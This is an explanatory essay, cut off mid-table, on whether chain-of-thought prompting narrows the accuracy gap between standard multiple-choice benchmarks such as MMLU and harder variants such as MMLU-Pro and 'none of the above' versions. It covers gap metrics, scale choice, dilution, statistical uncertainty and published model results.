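# Does chain-of-thought prompting close the gap on harder multiple-choice tests, and what does the remaining gap show about reasoning?

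## Multiple-choice tests, harder versions of them, and step-by-step answers

A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Multiple-choice tests are the usual way to measure a model's knowledge and reasoning, because they cost little to run and a computer can mark them exactly. Strong models now get most questions on the older tests right, so researchers alter those tests, for example by adding wrong options or replacing an option with "None of the above" (NOTA). Models score lower on the altered versions. Models also tend to do better on problems with several steps when prompted to write out the steps before answering, which researchers call chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting. Does CoT prompting recover the accuracy lost on harder tests? If some of the loss remains, is it a failure of reasoning, or does it have a more ordinary cause, such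 as a bad question or a tendency to avoid NOTA?

The sample prompt published with the test in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) includes a question about how many whole numbers there are from 25 to 100, counting both ends. The options are (A) 75, (B) 76, (C) 22 and (D) 23, and the correct answer is B. A researcher can put this question to a model in four ways.

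1. Original options, direct answer. The model gives a letter at once, with no written working. It may have arrived at 76 internally, or 76 may only look likelier than the other three.
2. Original options, CoT. The model writes that 100 minus 25 is 75, adds one because both ends count, gets 76 and finds it at B.
3. NOTA-keyed, direct answer. Option B now reads "None of the above". B is still the right letter, but 76 has gone from the list, and a model that leans towards the nearest plausible number will take 75.
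4. NOTA-keyed, CoT. The model works its way to 76 as before and fails to find it. It then has to trust its own sum over the tempting 75 and choose B.

Over a few thousand questions, we can compare how much a model's accuracy falls from the original to the NOTA-keyed version when it answers directly with how much it falls when it writes out its steps. The steps should help a good deal with the counting question, since the sum is the same whatever the options are, but many questions can't be worked out independently of their options.

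### The parts of a question

A multiple-choice item consists of a question and a list of options. The key is the option that the test counts as correct, and the others are distractors. A good distractor is the answer a solver reaches by making a particular mistake, such as 75, which results from subtracting and forgetting to add one. The distractors 22 and 23 are weak because a solver who sees that they are far too small can answer by elimination, ruling them out and guessing between the other two, with a one-in-two chance of being right without having counted anything.

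The guessing level is the accuracy expected from blind guessing, which is 25 percent with four options and 10 percent with ten. It assumes that the guesser is equally likely to pick any option, so it doesn't apply to a model that never picks "none of the above" (NOTA). Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *None of the Above, Less of the Right* that if NOTA replaces a distractor on a four-option question, such a model is choosing among three options, and its guessing level rises to 33 percent. If NOTA replaces the correct answer, the model scores zero because NOTA is then the right choice.

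Some questions have one correct option and several false ones. Others, which *WiCkeD* (Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe, 2025) calls single-best-answer questions, have several defensible options, one of which is best. The difference matters when the key, the option marked correct, is removed. Without "4" among the options, "What is 2 + 2?" has no correct answer on the list. Tam and colleagues contrast this kind of question with one asking for the name of an unborn vertebrate that has developed the basic structure of its kind. The key is "a fetus", and the other options include "an embryo", the stage just before. If "none of the above" (NOTA) replaces "a fetus", a sensible solver may well choose "an embryo", and the test will mark that wrong.

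### The tests that recur

MMLU, the test by Hendrycks and colleagues, has 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Students collected the questions from free online sources, and the collection contains mistakes. For *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema, Leang and colleagues checked 100 questions from each subject by hand and labelled errors such as a wrong answer key, no correct option or more than one correct option. The resulting set of 5,700 questions, called MMLU-Redux, was meant to check MMLU's quality, not to make the test harder.

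Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) made such an attempt with *MMLU-Pro*. They removed the easy MMLU questions, added harder ones from other sources and raised the number of options from four to as many as ten. The resulting test has 12,032 questions. Because 17 percent of them have fewer than ten options, random guessing would score closer to 11 percent than 10.

GPQA is a set of 448 four-option questions that specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote so that a web search would not reveal the answers. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes its hardest part, GPQA Diamond, as the 198 questions that both expert checkers got right and most skilled non-experts got wrong.

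MedQA's questions come from medical licensing exams. In *What Disease does this Patient Have?*, Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020) assembled the 12,723 questions in its English part from real and mock US exams, and randomly deleted one wrong option from each to leave four. A typical question describes a patient and asks for the most likely cause or the most appropriate treatment. Because the task is to choose the best of the available options, MedQA is poorly suited to replacing the correct option with "none of the above" (NOTA).

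### Reading off an answer

There are two main ways to find out which option a model has chosen. Hendrycks and colleagues compared probabilities. Their prompt ends with "Answer:", and the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Whichever of A, B, C and D has the highest probability counts as the answer. Because the model doesn't have to write anything, this method suits a base model, which has learned only to predict text and may drift off topic in a free reply.

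An instruction-tuned model, which has been trained further to follow instructions, can simply reply. The researcher then extracts a letter from the text, either with a search pattern or, as *Mind the Gap* (2025) notes, with a second language model. The program that Wang and colleagues used for MMLU-Pro looks for the words "answer is" followed by a letter from A to J. If that fails, it tries another pattern. If both fail, it picks an option at random, so even an answer that breaks off halfway may still be marked correct.

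The two methods can disagree about the same model on the same question. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) gives the example of a reply that begins "A possible answer could be C", where the first token, "A", is an article rather than a choice. Some models rarely begin with a letter. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Look at the Text*, found that Llama 2 models begin with a space and that Gemma usually begins by repeating the word "Answer". A less common method, used in one set-up in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023), removes the option labels and requires the model to write out the text of its choice.

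A chain-of-thought answer normally gives its letter at the end, after the working, so researchers extract it from the text. If they take the direct answers from the model's probabilities instead, the two conditions differ in marking as well as in whether the model wrote any steps. Part of a difference in scores could then come from the marking.

### Prompted steps and trained steps

CoT prompting began with worked examples. An ordinary few-shot prompt opens with a few questions, each followed only by its answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put a short solution before each answer. In one example, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. The ordinary prompt gives only the total, 11. The CoT prompt first shows that two cans hold 6 balls, then adds 6 to 5. A model given a few such solutions will usually produce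 one of its own for the next question. Wei and colleagues wrote eight examples for most of their arithmetic tests. For the one multiple-choice arithmetic test, they took four examples from its training questions.

Chain-of-thought prompting doesn't require examples. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) introduced a method called zero-shot CoT in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*. They added "Let's think step by step" after the question and let the model write out its working. They then gave the model the question and that working, followed by a phrase such as "Therefore, among A through E, the answer is", and took the first capital letter in its output as the answer. With instruction-tuned models, a single prompt is enough. Tam and colleagues use one prompt that tells the model to think step by step and put its letter on the last line, and another that tells it to answer immediately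 without thinking step by step. The two prompts are otherwise worded almost identically, which makes the comparison clean.

Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring AI Reasoning* that a model goes through a fixed depth of computation for each token, so one pass cannot in general handle a problem whose number of steps depends on the input. Writing out the steps lets the model store partial results and build on them. If this theory is right, CoT should help most on questions that need several dependent steps and little on those that need one remembered fact.

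Reasoning models are trained to write long working even when the prompt doesn't ask for it. The Chinese company DeepSeek presented a widely used one in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to cover it, DeepSeek began with reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. The model attempted problems without human-written solutions to copy, and simple rules rewarded it for correct final answers and the right format. Later stages alternated this with fine-tuning on selected outputs. Smaller models can learn to do this with less computation through distillation, which is training on text written by the large model. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) describes how DeepSeek distilled R1 into existing Qwen and Llama models.

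A direct answer is harder to define for reasoning models. Older models normally answered directly unless prompted to use CoT, but with many 2026 models the researcher has to select direct answering as a setting. In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) switched thinking off where the model's software allowed it, and chose the lowest level of reasoning effort for OpenAI's gpt-oss models. A "direct" answer may therefore involve little written reasoning in one model and none in another.

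### What the harder versions change

Researchers have made tests harder in several ways, each of which adds a different kind of work for the solver. The table applies each way to the counting question.

| Change | What the solver sees | Guessing level |
|---|---|---|
| None (original) | 75, 76, 22, 23 | 25% |
| More distractors | 75, 76, 22, 23, 74, 77, 100, 125, 50, 51 | 10% |
| NOTA in place of a random option | for example 75, 76, 22, NOTA | 25% |
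| NOTA always in place of the key | 75, NOTA, 22, 23 | 25% |
| Reordered options | 23, 75, 76, 22 | 25% |
| Options withheld | the question alone | close to 0 |

Adding distractors keeps the correct answer among the options. A solver who can work out the answer has little extra to do besides read a longer list, but one who relies on elimination has to rule out many more options, some of them nearly correct. MMLU-Pro adds distractors, although it also changes the questions. Eltahir and colleagues avoid writing new distractors by merging the options of several questions on the same passage or topic, so that five four-option questions share a list of twenty. The risk of adding options is that a new one may also be correct.

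Elhady and colleagues replace a random option with "none of the above" (NOTA), so the solver must judge whether the best remaining option is correct. With four options, this removes the correct answer from about a quarter of the questions, so neither always choosing NOTA nor always avoiding it is a good policy.

*None of the Others* (2025) and one of the two conditions in Tam and colleagues replace the key with NOTA on every question, so the solver must always reject every substantive option. This demands a lot of a solver who expects one of those options to be correct, but a solver who notices the pattern could earn full marks by choosing NOTA every time.

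Reordering the options, or rewording the question without changing its meaning, should not make the question harder. If accuracy falls, the model was probably relying on the position of the options or on familiar phrasing. Eltahir and colleagues describe an earlier method with stricter scoring, CircularEval, which gives credit only if the model answers correctly under every rotation of the options. This lowers the chance of guessing a four-option question correctly to 1 in 256.

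Removing the options turns a multiple-choice item into a free-response question. The solver has to produce the answer and can't eliminate options or check a result against them. Marking is also harder, because a person or program has to decide whether a differently worded answer matches the key. Questions that begin "Which of the following" often make no sense without the options.

### Why researchers made them, and why they added CoT

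The first reason for making harder versions of existing tests was that, by mid-2024, the leading models' MMLU scores were so close that the models were hard to rank, as Wang and colleagues complained when they introduced MMLU-Pro. Altering an old test is also much faster and cheaper than writing a new one.

Another worry was contamination, in which test questions that circulate online end up in a model's training data, so a correct answer may be memorized. Nwadike and colleagues distinguish this from a milder problem, in which the model has learned a type of question from thousands of similar examples. *None of the Others* tried to distinguish reasoning from memorization by removing the answer that a model might have memorized. But a model that has memorized "76" can choose NOTA because 76 is missing, without calculating anything.

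A model may also answer by elimination. Test writers make up distractors for one question at a time, and a model may succeed by finding three of them implausible, in some cases without seeing the question. *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) raises this possibility. Replacing the correct answer with "none of the above" (NOTA) is a natural way to test it, because a model that always picks the least implausible of the other options will always be wrong.

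Researchers added a CoT condition because they saw the harder versions as tests of reasoning. Elhady and colleagues expected that noticing that the correct answer is missing would take more reasoning than recognizing it when it is present, so they also ran their models with CoT on the MMLU family of tests. Wang and colleagues believed that MMLU mostly tested knowledge, and they compared CoT with direct answering on MMLU-Pro, their replacement for it, to find out whether the new test required deliberate reasoning. Both comparisons rely on final accuracy. Nwadike and colleagues object to using final accuracy to measure reasoning because a correct letter gets the same score whether it comes from a memorized answer, a loose association or a valid chain of steps.

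## What it means for reasoning to close the gap

The gap is a model's accuracy on the original test minus its accuracy on the harder variant, with the same way of answering both times. A model that can answer directly or with CoT therefore has two gaps:

direct gap = (original, direct) − (harder, direct)

CoT gap = (original, CoT) − (harder, CoT)

The share of the gap that CoT closes compares the two:

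share closed = 1 − (CoT gap ÷ direct gap)

Suppose a model scores 90 percent on the original test and 60 percent on the harder variant when it answers directly, and 95 and 75 percent with CoT. The gap falls from 30 points to 20, so CoT closes a third of it. The share of the gap closed is 0 percent if CoT leaves the gap unchanged, 100 percent if the gap disappears, and negative if CoT widens it.

### Raising the score, shrinking the gap, removing the gap

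Saying that CoT helps on a harder test may mean that it raises the score on that test, shrinks the gap, or removes the gap. The table shows several results CoT could produce for the model above.

| Result | Original | Harder | Gap | Share closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | 90 | 60 | 30 | |
| CoT raises both scores equally | 95 | 65 | 30 | 0% |
| CoT raises the harder score more | 95 | 75 | 20 | 33% |
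| CoT raises only the original score | 95 | 60 | 35 | −17% |
| CoT lowers the original score | 80 | 60 | 20 | 33% |
| CoT brings both scores level | 95 | 95 | 0 | 100% |

CoT can raise the score on the harder variant whether the gap shrinks, grows or stays the same. The gap can also shrink when CoT improves neither score, as in the row where the original score drops to 80. The share of the gap closed therefore means little without the accuracies on the original and the harder variant, each with and without CoT.

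Elhady and colleagues' results show that CoT can raise scores substantially while barely narrowing the gap. On their NOTA variants of the MMLU tests, 14 open models averaged 41.9 percent with direct answering and 56.3 percent with CoT, a gain of 14.4 points. The average gap shrank from 5.6 points to 5.2, or by about 7 percent.

That 7 percent is the share of the gap closed when the gaps are averaged first. Averaging the 14 models' individual shares instead gives about −7 percent. Averaging the gaps first is safer because each share is divided by the model's direct gap, so a model with a small direct gap can dominate the average of the shares. For example, the gap for the base version of Mistral 7B went from 3.4 points to 11.6, a share of −241 percent.

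### The choice of scale

In the running example, CoT cuts the gap by ten percentage points, but the gap grows slightly when accuracy is measured in log-odds, another reasonable scale. The odds of a right answer are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so 90 percent accuracy means odds of 9 to 1. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio, which stretches the scale near 0 and 100 percent, where there is little room left to move. In log-odds, the step from 90 to 95 percent on the easier test is 0.75, slightly more than the 0.69 for the step from 60 to 75 percent on the harder test.

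| Measure of the gap | Direct | CoT |
|---|---|---|
| Points | 30 | 20 |
| Percentage of the original score lost | 33% | 21% |
| Chance-corrected points, four options | 40 | 27 |
| Log-odds | 1.79 | 1.85 |
| Mistakes on harder variant ÷ mistakes on original | 4 | 5 |

The last row helps to explain the disagreement. CoT halved the model's mistakes on the original test, from 10 percent to 5, but removed only three-eighths of them on the harder variant, from 40 percent to 25. If it had halved them on both, the scores would have been 95 and 80, and the gap would have fallen from 30 points to 15. A method that removes the same fraction of mistakes on both tests closes the gap by that fraction, even if it does nothing about whatever made the variant hard. The share of the gap closed is therefore best compared with the fraction of mistakes that CoT removes from the original test. Here CoT closed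 33 percent of the gap but removed 50 percent of the original test's mistakes, which is a poor result.

Psychologists ran into this problem decades ago. Statisticians call it an interaction when the effect of one change depends on another, as when the drop in accuracy on a harder test depends on the way of answering. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, imagined a memory experiment in which recall falls faster over time in one condition than in another. Recall is an indirect measure of the quality of the stored information, and nobody knows the curve that links the two. Loftus drew four plausible curves. With two of them, information faded faster in the condition where recall fell faster. With the third, it faded equally fast in both conditions, and with the fourth, the order reversed. Test accuracy is also an indirect measure of some ability, and the curve that links them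 is unknown too.

Rohrer and Arslan give an example with simulated data in *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*. A mentoring scheme cuts the share of staff who quit from 4.5 to 1.1 percent among remote workers and from 46.0 to 32.1 percent among on-site workers. The reduction is larger for on-site workers in percentage points (13.9 against 3.4), but larger for remote workers as a proportion of those who would have quit (76 percent against 30). Both descriptions are true, and which one matters depends on the decision being made. Rohrer and Arslan advise stating the scale and, where several are defensible, reporting the results on all of them.

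If CoT raises a score or removes a gap on one scale, such as points, it does so on every scale that keeps scores in the same order, such as log-odds. Whether CoT shrinks a gap without removing it can depend on the scale. But if CoT raises the score on the harder variant and lowers it on the original, the gap shrinks on every such scale. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, call this kind of result nonremovable, because no rescaling can undo it. Wang and colleagues describe a pattern of this form, in which CoT raises GPT-4o's score by 19 percent on MMLU-Pro but hurts models on MMLU, though the two tests contain different questions.

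Percentage loss is a misleading way to compare models when one starts near the guessing level. In *None of the Others*, OpenAI's o3-mini fell from 89 to 65 percent on the English MMLU when NOTA replaced every correct answer, and Llama-2-7B-Chat fell from 40 to 29 percent. Each lost about 27 percent of its score, but Llama-2 started only 15 points above the guessing level and lost 11 of them.

Chance correction deals with the guessing level directly. Suppose a solver knows the answer to a fraction k of the questions and guesses blindly among N options on the rest. Its accuracy A is then k + (1 − k)/N, and solving for k gives

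chance-corrected accuracy = (A − 1/N) ÷ (1 − 1/N)

Correcting for guessing matters when the harder variant has more options. A score of 40 percent with four options and a score of 28 percent with ten both correct to 0.20, so the 12-point fall may reflect no loss of knowledge. When "none of the above" replaces an option, the number of options stays the same. The correction then multiplies both gaps by the same amount (4/3 with four options), so the share closed doesn't change.

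The correction for guessing assumes that a solver either knows the answer or guesses blindly, which Lord (1974), in *Formula Scoring and Number-Right Scoring*, called "usually totally implausible". Solvers often rule out an option or two first. Frary (1988), in *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)*, notes that this kind of scoring does not aim to discourage such informed guesses. A model that avoids NOTA violates the assumption more severely. Gemma-7B-Instruct got 7 percent on the NOTA-keyed MMLU, which corrects to −0.24. A model with no knowledge would score about zero if it guessed blindly, so the negative score is a sign of avoidance. A percentage loss also makes no sense for a quantity that can go below zero, which is why *None of the Others* reports its percentages on plain accuracy.

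For one test with a fixed number of options, points are the easiest to interpret because each point is a fixed share of the questions. Chance correction is better when the number of options changes, and log-odds are a useful check when some scores are close to 100 percent. A claim that CoT shrinks the gap is much stronger if it holds in both points and log-odds.

### Dilution

Another advantage of points is that they add up across groups of questions, so we can work out what a small overall gap means when a variant has changed only some of the keys.

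If a random one of N options gives way to NOTA, the key disappears from only 1/N of the altered questions. Some questions may also stay as they were. Elhady and colleagues left 20.3 percent of MMLU and 16.8 percent of MMLU-Pro alone because a classifier had flagged them as single-best-answer questions. The share of NOTA-keyed questions is then:

- for MMLU, 0.797 ÷ 4, or about 20 percent
- for MMLU-Pro, 0.832 ÷ 10, or about 8 percent (nearer 9, since some of its questions have fewer than ten options)

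Suppose that a model loses 40 points on NOTA-keyed questions and nothing elsewhere. Its overall gap will be about 8 points on MMLU and about 3 on MMLU-Pro. On a variant that replaces the key in every question, the gap would be 40 points. The same behaviour produces all three figures, although they look like evidence of very different weaknesses.

A model that scores 90 percent on the original test and then never chooses NOTA can lose at most 18 points on MMLU through the NOTA-keyed questions, and about 7.5 on MMLU-Pro. A 5-point drop on MMLU-Pro would be two-thirds of the maximum loss from those questions.

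The full calculation has to include the questions that keep their key but lose a distractor:

overall gap = (altered share) × [(1/N) × loss on NOTA-keyed questions + (1 − 1/N) × loss on questions that keep their key]

The second loss can be negative, because a model that never picks NOTA is guessing among fewer options. If such a model knows nothing and each question has four options, its accuracy drops from 25 percent to 0 on the quarter of questions that are NOTA-keyed and rises from 25 to 33 percent on the rest. These effects cancel, so its overall gap is zero even though it fails every NOTA-keyed question. A small gap in a weak model is therefore not evidence of robustness.

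If all the lost accuracy comes from questions whose correct answer is "none of the above" (NOTA), including the other questions in the average shrinks the direct-prompting gap and the CoT gap by the same factor, so the share of the gap that CoT closes is still correct. If CoT also changes results on the other questions, for instance by making the model more willing to choose NOTA when the correct answer is listed, the overall share mixes two effects. Reporting accuracy separately for the two groups of questions would avoid this problem.

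### Why the comparison needs four cells

The share closed comes from four accuracies, one for each combination of test version and way of answering. To attribute a difference between them to CoT, a researcher has to hold everything else fixed:

- the questions, including which option NOTA replaced
- the models
- the number of worked examples in the prompt
- the way of marking

Few experiments do all of this. Elhady and colleagues gave their models five worked examples for direct answering and none for CoT. At least one example usually had NOTA as the correct answer, so the models learned something about NOTA in the direct condition that they did not learn in the CoT condition. The benefit from CoT could therefore be larger than the 0.4-point fall in the average gap. MMLU and MMLU-Pro differ in their questions, and the fall in score from one to the other combines the effects of more options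 and harder material.

Other studies have only two of the cells. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) gave six models CoT prompts on 68 medical questions, in original and NOTA-keyed forms, but didn't test direct answering. One model lost 26 points on the NOTA-keyed form. If it would have lost 50 points answering directly, CoT closed nearly half the gap; if it would have lost 20, CoT widened it. The study can establish that a gap remains under CoT, but not how much CoT helped. Using a direct gap from another study wouldn't fix that, because the questions would be different.

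### How uncertain a gap is

A gap measured on a few dozen questions is a rough estimate of the gap on all the questions the test might have contained. The standard error is the usual measure of this uncertainty, and a 95 percent confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate.

In the study by Bedi and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 answered 63 of the 68 original questions correctly and 57 of the NOTA-keyed ones, a gap of 8.8 points. Treating the two scores as if they came from unrelated sets of questions gives a standard error of 5.5 points and an interval from about −2 to 20. But the questions come in pairs, and Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends working with the difference on each question. That difference is 1 if the model went from right to wrong, −1 if it went from wrong to right, and 0 if nothing changed. Let b be the number of questions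 that went from right to wrong and c the number that went the other way, out of n questions:

gap = (b − c) ÷ n

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) ÷ n

Pairing usually narrows the interval, since a question that is easy in one version tends to be easy in the other. How much it helps depends on how many questions the model gets right in only one version. For DeepSeek-R1, b − c must be 6, and c can't exceed 5 because the model got only five of the original questions wrong.

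| Right to wrong (b) | Wrong to right (c) | Standard error | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 3.4 points | 2 to 16 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.5 points | 0 to 18 |
| 11 | 5 | 5.8 points | −3 to 20 |

The same two scores are compatible with a fairly clear gap or with none. Bedi and colleagues used the McNemar test, which uses only the answers that switched between right and wrong, and tests whether more of them went in one direction than chance would explain. In the test's exact form, six switches in one direction and none in the other give a p-value of 0.03, while seven and one give 0.07. The significant decline they found for DeepSeek-R1 would therefore require every switch to go the same way, unless they used an approximate form. They report only the totals, so readers can't check this.

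Their printed intervals seem to come from a slightly different set of questions, so they are best set aside. The interval for DeepSeek-R1 runs from 2.70 to 18.92 points, or 2/74 to 14/74, and all the other bounds are also whole numbers of 74ths. Intervals resampled from 68 questions should have bounds in 68ths.

Showing that CoT shrinks the gap is harder than showing that a gap exists, because it depends on four noisy scores. The same method applies, using each question's loss under direct answering minus its loss under CoT. The average of these differences is the estimated improvement, and the standard error of that average gives its uncertainty. Suppose a gap falls from 30 points to 20 on 68 questions. If no question switches from wrong to right, and direct and CoT losses occur independently, the margin of error is about 14 points either way, which is more than the 10-point improvement.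 With 1,000 questions, it would be about 4 points.

The formula above doesn't apply to the share closed, because the share is a ratio. One option is the bootstrap, which draws questions at random from the test, with repeats, and recalculates the share thousands of times. Each draw has to keep the four answers to a question together. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions for a similar reason, because different wordings of one question are not independent evidence. If the direct gap is close to zero, the interval for the share will rightly be very wide.

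On small tests even these intervals are too narrow. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests with a known true accuracy. With 100 questions, a standard 95 percent interval contained that accuracy only 92.5 percent of the time. Bootstrap intervals were also too narrow, including in paired comparisons. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals for small tests but say the standard ones work with thousands of questions.

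Elhady and colleagues report margins, typically between 1 and 2 points, beside their average gaps. These margins are the spread across five versions of each test, in which NOTA replaced different randomly chosen options. All five versions use the same questions, so the margins don't show how much the gap would change with a different set of questions.

When a model's answers vary from run to run, asking each question several times makes it possible to detect smaller differences in scores. Miller gives the example of a test with 198 questions, the size of GPQA Diamond. Under plausible assumptions, with one answer per question, a difference has to be 13.2 points to be detected 80% of the time. With ten answers per question, it has to be only 7.5 points.

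## More options and harder questions: where step-by-step reasoning narrows the gap

For GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model in mid-2024, CoT closes about half the gap between MMLU and MMLU-Pro. GPT-4o scored 33.7 points lower on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU when it answered directly, and 16.1 points lower with CoT. MMLU-Pro has both more distractors and more questions that need calculation, and writing out the steps could help with either.

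### How Wang and colleagues built MMLU-Pro

Wang and colleagues started by removing easy questions. They gave 13,937 MMLU questions to eight small models, including Llama 2 and Gemma-7B, and dropped the 5,886 that more than four of the models got right. This removed 60 percent of the business questions and 57 percent of the history questions, but only 16 percent of the mathematics questions.

They then added 5,222 new questions. Most (4,083) came from a website of science and engineering problems. Another 598 came from TheoremQA, which tests the use of theorems, and 541 from SciBench, a set of college science exam questions. The website and TheoremQA supply answers but no options, so GPT-4-Turbo wrote three wrong options for each of their questions. It then wrote six more for every question in the test, including those from MMLU.

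Human experts checked the answers and removed questions that needed a picture or didn't suit the format. Gemini 1.5 Pro then flagged distractors that might be correct, and the experts deleted the ones that were. They recorded 2,266 such cases, and the deletions left some questions with fewer than ten options.

The mix of old and new questions varies a lot by subject. All the law, history, health and philosophy questions come from MMLU, while 93 percent of the engineering questions and 71 percent of the business questions come from the website.

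The filtering affects any comparison with MMLU. Removing easy questions lowers scores even if nothing else changes, and it lowers them most for the models used to filter. Gemma-7B, one of those eight models, has the largest direct gap in the table below. If the filter models answered directly, as small models usually do on MMLU, the remaining questions are also disproportionately ones that direct answering gets wrong, which would leave CoT more room to raise scores.

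### Scores with and without CoT

Wang and colleagues tested five models both ways on both tests. The gaps and shares below follow from their scores.

| Model | MMLU direct | MMLU CoT | MMLU-Pro direct | MMLU-Pro CoT | Direct gap | CoT gap | Share closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.2 | 88.7 | 53.5 | 72.6 | 33.7 | 16.1 | 52% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 86.7 | 86.5 | 48.4 | 63.7 | 38.3 | 22.8 | 40% |
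| Phi-3-medium | 78.0 | 79.4 | 47.5 | 55.7 | 30.5 | 23.7 | 22% |
| Llama-3-8B | 66.6 | 62.7 | 31.5 | 35.4 | 35.1 | 27.3 | 22% |
| Gemma-7B | 66.0 | 62.4 | 27.0 | 33.7 | 39.0 | 28.7 | 26% |

CoT raised GPT-4o's score by 1.5 points on MMLU and 19.1 points on MMLU-Pro, narrowing the gap between them by 17.6 points. GPT-4-Turbo lost 0.2 points on MMLU and gained 15.3 on MMLU-Pro. GPT-4o's gap also narrows on other scales, by 55 percent after correction for guessing and by 39 percent in log-odds. CoT removed 41 percent of GPT-4o's mistakes on MMLU-Pro but only 12 percent of those on MMLU, so the larger gain on MMLU-Pro isn't only due to there being more mistakes to correct.

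The smaller models' results are less impressive. Llama-3-8B's gap narrowed by 7.8 points, but half of that came from a lower score on MMLU. Llama-3-8B and Gemma-7B, both base models, account for nearly all the loss in MMLU scores that CoT caused in these experiments.

Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, tested 14 models on MMLU and MMLU-Pro, with direct answers and with CoT, and gave no worked examples in either condition. They don't calculate the gap between the tests, but it can be calculated from their scores. With direct answers, the average fell from 71.6 percent on MMLU to 43.3 on MMLU-Pro, a gap of 28.3 points. With CoT, it fell from 74.8 to 53.7, a gap of 21.1 points. CoT therefore closed about a quarter of the gap on average, and just under half for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The gap widened only for the two weakest models, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B.

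All 14 models also did better on MMLU with CoT, by 3.2 points on average. So Wang and colleagues' claim that CoT hurts performance on MMLU doesn't hold in general.

The way answers were marked may explain part of one of the largest effects. CoT narrowed Qwen 2 72B's gap by 15 points, but the program that extracts answers couldn't read 12.2 percent of the model's direct answers on MMLU-Pro, compared with 2.0 percent of its CoT answers. When Sprague and colleagues put worked examples in both prompts, the unreadable shares fell to 2.6 and 0.8 percent, and CoT narrowed the gap by only 10 points.

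### Most of the narrowing comes from calculation

To find out which questions CoT helps with, Sprague and colleagues checked whether the question or the model's written answer contained an equals sign. If so, the problem probably involves an equation or a sum. The table averages the results for their 14 models and converts them into gains per question.

| | MMLU | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Share of questions with "=" | 10% | 42% |
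| CoT gain on questions with "=" | 21 points | 25 points |
| CoT gain on other questions | 1.7 points | 2.3 points |
| CoT gain overall | 3.6 points | 11.7 points |

CoT helps with calculation questions almost as much on MMLU, which has four options per question, as on MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten. The main difference is that calculation questions make up four times as large a share of MMLU-Pro. If they made up the same share of MMLU, and the gain on each kind of question stayed the same, CoT would add about 9.6 points there instead of 3.6. The different mix of questions therefore explains roughly three-quarters of the narrowing, and nearly all the rest comes from a larger gain on each calculation question.

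This division is rough. If the equals sign appears only in the model's working, the same question can count as calculation for one model and not for another. The two sets of calculation questions also differ in difficulty.

Results by subject show the same pattern. On MMLU-Pro, CoT raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 23.6 to 44.8 percent in mathematics, from 29.4 to 45.6 in business and from 27.9 to 41.4 in physics. Many of the business questions involve calculations with money. On MMLU's elementary mathematics questions, which have only four options, CoT raised the same model's score from 46.8 to 88.4 percent.

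MMLU-Pro's law questions all come from MMLU, and few of them involve calculation. With CoT, GPT-4o scored 51.0 percent on these questions, compared with 76.1 percent in mathematics, so much of their difficulty remains even when the model writes out its steps.

Sprague and colleagues found a similar pattern beyond these two tests, in 1,218 comparisons of CoT with direct answering from 110 papers. CoT added an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks such as sorting words, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On everything else, scores averaged 56.8 percent with CoT and 56.1 without.

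The same researchers also tested whether the benefit comes from planning a solution or from carrying it out. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, Llama 3.1 8B scored 20.1 percent with direct answers and 19.6 percent when it first wrote a plan as a short computer program and then answered at once. When it worked through the plan step by step, it scored 78.7 percent. The plan alone didn't help, and almost all of the gain came from doing the arithmetic in writing. This fits the idea that written steps let a model store partial results.

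### Adding options and changing nothing else

CoT's advantage on MMLU-Pro may come mostly from calculation, which leaves open whether it also helps with the extra distractors. The ideal experiment would test the same models on the same questions with four options and with ten, both with and without CoT. Several studies have run parts of this experiment.

*Resurrecting saturated LLM benchmarks with adversarial encoding* (Ivanov and Volkov, 2025) added city names as extra options to the biology part of WMDP, a four-option test of knowledge relevant to weapons. For example, the new options for a question about which body cavity contains the pituitary gland include Kyoto and Minsk. Going from four options to ten lowered scores by 9 to 13 percent of their original value, and going to 26 lowered them by 11 to 17 percent. A sample prompt from the study includes an instruction not to explain the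 answer, so the models probably answered directly here too.

Fewer lucky guesses can't explain the whole drop. If a model either knows the answer or guesses blindly, and scores 85 percent with four options, it would score 82 percent with ten, a relative loss of under 4 percent. If it could rule out absurd additions when guessing, such as "Kyoto" in a question about body cavities, it would lose nothing. Long lists seem to interfere with direct answers even when the added options are absurd.

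Song, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways …*, compared five answer options with eleven on 300 GSM8K problems, using models that wrote out their steps. People marked the steps separately from the final choice. The table shows results for the condition in which the correct answer was always among the options.

| Model | Change in correct choices, 5 to 11 options | Change in correct reasoning |
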